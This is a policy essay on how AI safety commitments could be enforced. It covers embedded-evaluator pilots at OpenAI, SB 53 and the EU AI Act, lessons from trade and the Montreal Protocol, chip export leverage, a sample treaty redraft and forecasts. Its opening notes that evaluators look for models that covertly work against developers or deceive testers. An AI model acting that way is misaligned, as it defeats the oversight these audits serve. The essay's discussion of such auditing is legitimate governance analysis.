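- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
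- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, and the two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce is reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

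The access in OpenAI's pilot is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, under which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this plausible but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's earlier pledge, which OpenAI's announcement does not mention. Both judgements can be right because the accord requires less than Altman's pledge, which shows how a company that has made two promises about the same thing can report on the easier one.

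| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people; first assessment took 11 weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
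| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to describe limits | Can say whether redactions were justified | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can report which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI's terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

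The other restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings without redactions. If Transluce found that an unreleased model regularly deceives its testers, while the released models do not, it could tell the committee but not the public. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so this restriction covers the models outsiders know least about.

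Transluce is not taking payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing power. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on requests for more access. Disagreements go first to OpenAI employees and executives. The two plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. For now the pilot gives OpenAI some outside scrutiny at little risk and the public more information.

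### When a law requires a framework

A government can make a pledge enforceable by requiring companies to make one and keep it. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as measures that now call for frameworks like the ones companies first wrote voluntarily.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

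SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which are at most one million dollars per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the strictest rules. Under the deterrence condition, even a certain penalty of this size would rarely outweigh the gain from releasing a valuable model early. Several violations or the publicity of a lawsuit would strengthen the deterrent.

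SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it publishes and explains any material change within 30 days. Anthropic publicly explained its February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a similar change to a framework under SB 53 could be legal. Anthropic meets the law's requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so California may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

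The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published the month before offers one way to show that they comply, and its safety chapter asks for a safety framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, must still obey the AI Act.

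The act allows the European Commission to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum applies only to banned uses of AI. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the power to fine, and gave developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of 600 million euros, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can impose the fine without a vote of the member states. Its proposal to suspend trade concessions for Israel did need such a vote, and Germany and Italy needed only a few allies to block it.

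Both laws still depend on the quality of companies' written commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or to judge whether its planned response to a risk was adequate. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards without describing them, California's Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the ones the company chose were inappropriate. The Commission is less constrained by vague wording because it can judge a developer against the AI Act's own requirements as well as the developer's framework.

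## Predicting enforcement of AI commitments from the trade record

AI agreements have no enforcement record yet, so forecasts have to draw on other treaties. Trade agreements are a sensible comparison because many of the same governments would have to enforce AI commitments, and they would be just as reluctant to lose business or offend an ally. But the trade record is a good guide only if the conditions that led to enforcement in trade also exist in AI.

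### Three patterns from trade

Governments use broad values clauses mostly after sudden, visible events. By Saltnes's count, the EU acted on about 15 of 21 coups in African, Caribbean and Pacific states, but on only about 8 of the 19 other occasions when it could have used its clause. This pattern seems to have weakened with the African coups since 2020.

AI policy also moves faster after a shock. In July 2026 US lawmakers were already trying to add three limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November a spy scandal hit Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus for limits was growing (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). By 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed had agreed to attach three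 bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The scandal concerned spying rather than unsafe AI, and it helped bills that already existed. After a serious AI accident, governments would probably also pass whatever bills were ready, even if those bills did not address the cause. Slower developments get less attention. For example, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, and no penalty followed.

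Enforcement also falls mostly on weaker partners. The EU withdrew tariff preferences from Myanmar, Belarus, Sri Lanka and Cambodia but left Israel's in place, and every rapid response case under the USMCA has been against Mexico. This is partly because the clauses in agreements with richer partners, such as Canada and New Zealand, are harder to use. If enforcement of AI commitments follows this pattern, the United States and China are the least likely targets, although a breach by either would matter most.

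A strong country sometimes gives way. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in presidential elections. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. The EU had a ruling from outside judges and permission to retaliate, and no AI agreement provides either.

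The third pattern is that governments use narrow duties with deadlines and a named target more than broad ones. The United States has brought about 40 cases over individual Mexican workplaces since 2021, while the broader labour chapters produced one ruling on Guatemala and one on South Korea. This pattern probably applies to AI more directly than the other two. Because xAI's promise of a safety framework had a date, critics could show that the company had missed the deadline.

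All three patterns come from a small number of cases, and the EU or the United States was the enforcer in nearly all of them.

### How AI differs from trade

A careless AI developer can harm people in the country that would have to enforce the commitment. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) points out that people anywhere can use a model online, and that someone could release an AI-designed pathogen far from where the model was built. Torture in a foreign prison does little harm to other countries by comparison, so governments should have a stronger motive to enforce AI commitments than human rights clauses.

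Climate policy suggests that this motive may not be enough. Every country suffers from global emissions, but each would prefer that the others pay to cut them. After a conference in 1988, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut their emissions by 20% by 2005, and Barrett reports that none of them did. A government worried about unsafe AI may likewise hope that another government will confront the country responsible.

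AI commitments are also often made by companies. A regulator can fine a company without causing a diplomatic crisis, much as the United States can act against one Mexican factory without penalising the whole country. Governments can also use their own laws against foreign companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' AI rules, counts rulings on foreign AI providers as one measure of enforcement capacity.

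Companies can rewrite their own pledges. Anthropic, for example, tested its models late and then gave itself more time between tests. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a similar weakness. A country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to make up 130 tonnes in the next period, but the limit for that period needed the country's consent. Barrett calls the penalty "phantom" because the country could insist on a limit high enough to cancel it out.

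A breach of an AI commitment is harder to police than a coup because a company can train a dangerous model in a data centre without anyone outside noticing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how chip tracking, inspections and export controls could help outsiders verify an agreed limit on computing power, but considers only whether the methods are technically feasible. Governments would still have to act on what the inspectors found. In the Vietnam case, the EU did not suspend its agreement even though the facts were largely agreed.

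Other differences make enforcement less likely than in trade. Only a few companies and countries supply the most advanced models and chips. When the EU raised tariffs on Cambodian clothing, European shops could buy from other countries, but a government that cut off a leading AI supplier might badly hurt its own companies. The most important suppliers are also in rival countries, and Drezner argues that adversaries seldom give in to sanctions.

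The biggest obstacle to enforcing AI commitments is that existing AI agreements give members no benefits that could be taken away, so members can expect to lose nothing from formal penalties, even if inspectors catch every breach.

### Proposals with a real penalty

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose AI rules and enforcement met a minimum standard. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. National regulators would deal with AI companies directly, which would reduce the risk of international inspectors leaking trade secrets to rival states.

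The proposal borrows from the international regimes for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The share of countries complying with the international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much greater compliance reduced money laundering.

The stronger version of their plan would certify a country only if it wrote the trade restrictions into its own law. Penalties would then follow automatically unless governments changed the rules. In the dispute over Israel, by contrast, trade benefits continue unless enough EU governments vote to suspend them. The stronger version would be harder to launch, and if one important country left, others could follow.

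Automatic penalties would also put more political pressure on the decision to certify. An organisation would have to declare that the United States or China had failed, and Trager and colleagues expect powerful countries to disagree about how to run it. The EU's decision to readmit Sri Lanka to GSP+ despite reports of widespread torture shows how lenient such an organisation could be.

Other proposals rely on chips alone. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", set out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, with a central body that would track all AI chip sales. The body would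 normally approve sales between members, but the draft includes no such presumption for chipmaking machines. Both plans would give members a benefit they could later lose.

### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for using trade to protect something all countries share. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty's trade provision (UNEP, *Article 4*) required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members could exempt a non-member that followed the same rules and supplied data to prove it.

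According to Barrett, the threat of the Montreal Protocol's trade bans was enough that members never had to impose them. South Korea is the most important example. Its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was growing, and it initially estimated that giving them up would cost much more than the aid it expected. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992 (OECD, *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol*, 1997).

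The trade threat did not work by itself. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries with their costs. India and China had said they would join only with such help. Once they joined, the remaining countries had few non-members left to trade with. The OECD does not try to separate the effect of the trade threat from that of the money. Barrett (2024) finds a similar design in the treaty's later amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, where pressure to join grows with membership.

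An AI treaty would lack several of these advantages. The companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements, and DuPont announced in 1986 that alternatives could be widely available within five years. An AI company that gives up its most advanced model has no obvious replacement to sell. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) calls the treaty's history "remarkably particular", which is a good reason not to copy it too closely.

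The treaty's history also counts against part of the plan by Trager and colleagues. Its members considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage. A ban on goods whose supply chains involve uncertified AI would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because a customs officer cannot tell from a product whether its designer used a chatbot. Restrictions on chips, or on AI services themselves, would be easier to enforce.

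Even physical goods are hard to control. The OECD put illegal trade in the chemicals at 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s. EIA, an environmental campaign group, cites a review of 20 countries that found their licensing systems varied widely and hardly anyone had checked whether they worked (EIA, 2025). Advanced chips are small and valuable, so smugglers have at least as much reason to move them.

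Barrett's general warnings also apply to AI. The threat of a harsher punishment is often less credible, because imposing it would also hurt the country that does so or risk a trade war. And when negotiators add penalties to a treaty, governments may weaken its obligations so that they never face them, which could leave a treaty with strong sanctions that requires almost nothing.

### Chips as leverage

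The United States already restricts chip exports under its own law, so it does not need a treaty or a vote by other countries. In this respect chip controls resemble unilateral tariff preferences, which governments have withdrawn more readily than treaty benefits. The bills Faisal describes would bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. Washington still allows sales of the older H200 case by case.

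However, these restrictions are a poor way to enforce a safety commitment. The United States imposes them on China as a rival, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that China could regain access by testing its models more carefully. If the United States withholds the chips however China behaves, it cannot also threaten to withhold them over a breach. It can only threaten to withhold what it still allows China to buy. It probably has more leverage over friendly countries that want to build data centres, so enforcement would again fall on weaker partners.

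Timing is also a problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later breaks the deal. One likely reason is that chips keep working after delivery, so a government could comply for three years, fill its data centres and then leave. The draft agreement on superintelligence would let its council cap the world's yearly chip production to limit a related danger.

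A group of countries would also have to act together. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022) uses a theoretical model and an experiment to study what happens when players make trade cooperation depend on contributions to a shared good. Linking produced unreliable results when each player decided alone. It worked better under a joint agreement, but a majority had to agree and be bound by the decision. The theory also favours requiring a minimum number of members before the agreement takes effect.

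### Redrafting a vague commitment

If a group of governments declared that "the parties recognise the importance of safe AI and will encourage developers to test advanced models where appropriate", no government could show that another had broken the commitment.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that a useful test of a reporting duty is whether it names an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence. The redraft below names all four. Its signatory numbers are guesses, based loosely on the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the 20 or so behind the September 2026 call for mandatory testing and the nine governments listed under the Paris Call.

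| Change | New wording | Likely signatories | Who drops out or returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original sentence | 28 | Nobody |
| Trigger | Each party shall require developers to send the secretariat an independent evaluation 30 days before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | 18 | Governments that do not want to pass a testing law |
| Fact-finder | Three experts from other countries decide within 60 days of a complaint whether a breach occurred | 9 | Governments that fear for company secrets or dislike outside judgement |
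| Default response | The penalty starts 30 days after a finding unless two thirds of the other parties vote to stop it | 5 | Governments that want to decide each case politically |
| Partial penalty | The developer concerned loses licence-free access to new advanced chips from other parties until it complies | 8 | A few governments return because the penalty is limited and membership brings easier access to chips |

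The threshold of 10^26 operations matches California's SB 53. Trager and colleagues used 10^24 as their example in 2023, so the parties would need a quick way to update the figure. They could also copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption and let developers in non-member countries buy chips on the same terms if they submit the same evaluations.

Suppose Tavora is one of the eight members and a Tavoran company releases a model without an evaluation. Another member complains on 1 March. The experts have until 30 April to report. If they find a breach that day, the company loses its licence-free access on 30 May unless five of the seven other members vote to prevent it. Under the original sentence, Tavora could reply that it had not considered testing appropriate.

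Deterrence depends most on the default response. For example, the company might gain 200 million euros from early release and face a 50% chance of a finding. The penalty, losing easy access to chips, would cost it 600 million. If governments had to vote for each penalty and did so after 10% of findings, the expected loss would be 30 million euros (0.5 × 0.1 × 600). If the penalty applied by default and went ahead after 80% of findings, the expected loss would be 240 million, and the company would do better to wait for the evaluation.

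Which countries remain matters more than the loss of 20 of the 28 signatories, because without the United States the members could not offer licence-free access to American chips, and the penalty would be close to worthless. The United States did not sign the much weaker Paris Call, so it would probably refuse this text too. A version without the chip penalty might attract more countries, but the process would then end with the experts' finding, as it did in the South Korean labour case. South Korea did change its law, so even that version would be better than the original sentence.

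### Predictions

These predictions are the author's inferences from the trade record and from events up to 5 December 2026. The probabilities are rough judgements.

| Prediction | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 March 2027, the United States will have enacted a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China | 75% | No such law by that date |
| By 31 December 2027, at least one leading AI company will have loosened a threshold or deadline in its safety framework, and no regulator will have penalised it for the change | 90% | No company loosens its framework, or a regulator penalises every company that does |
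| Before the end of 2028, no government will withdraw a trade benefit from another country for breaking an international AI agreement | 97% | An official decision that withdraws a benefit and cites the breach |
| Before the end of 2028, no government will block chip exports to a country because it fails an AI safety standard | 90% | A law or licensing decision that gives this as the reason |
| By 31 December 2028, a public authority will have fined a leading AI developer under a law on advanced AI, and the first such fine will be for a missing or late report or a false statement | 55% | No fine by that date, or a first fine mainly for the danger of the model itself |

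The chip ban is the earliest test of whether governments act faster after a shock, but it is an imperfect one because Congress was considering the limits before the scandal. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also raises the possibility that President Trump will bargain over the final text.

The prediction about fines is the least certain, because it depends on a regulator acting within about two years, but it is also the most informative. A regulator can easily prove that a report was late, whereas fining a company for the danger of its model would mean defending a contested scientific judgement in court. If the first fine were for a model's danger, AI regulators would be doing something that trade officials have usually avoided, and the trade record would be a worse guide to AI than it now appears.
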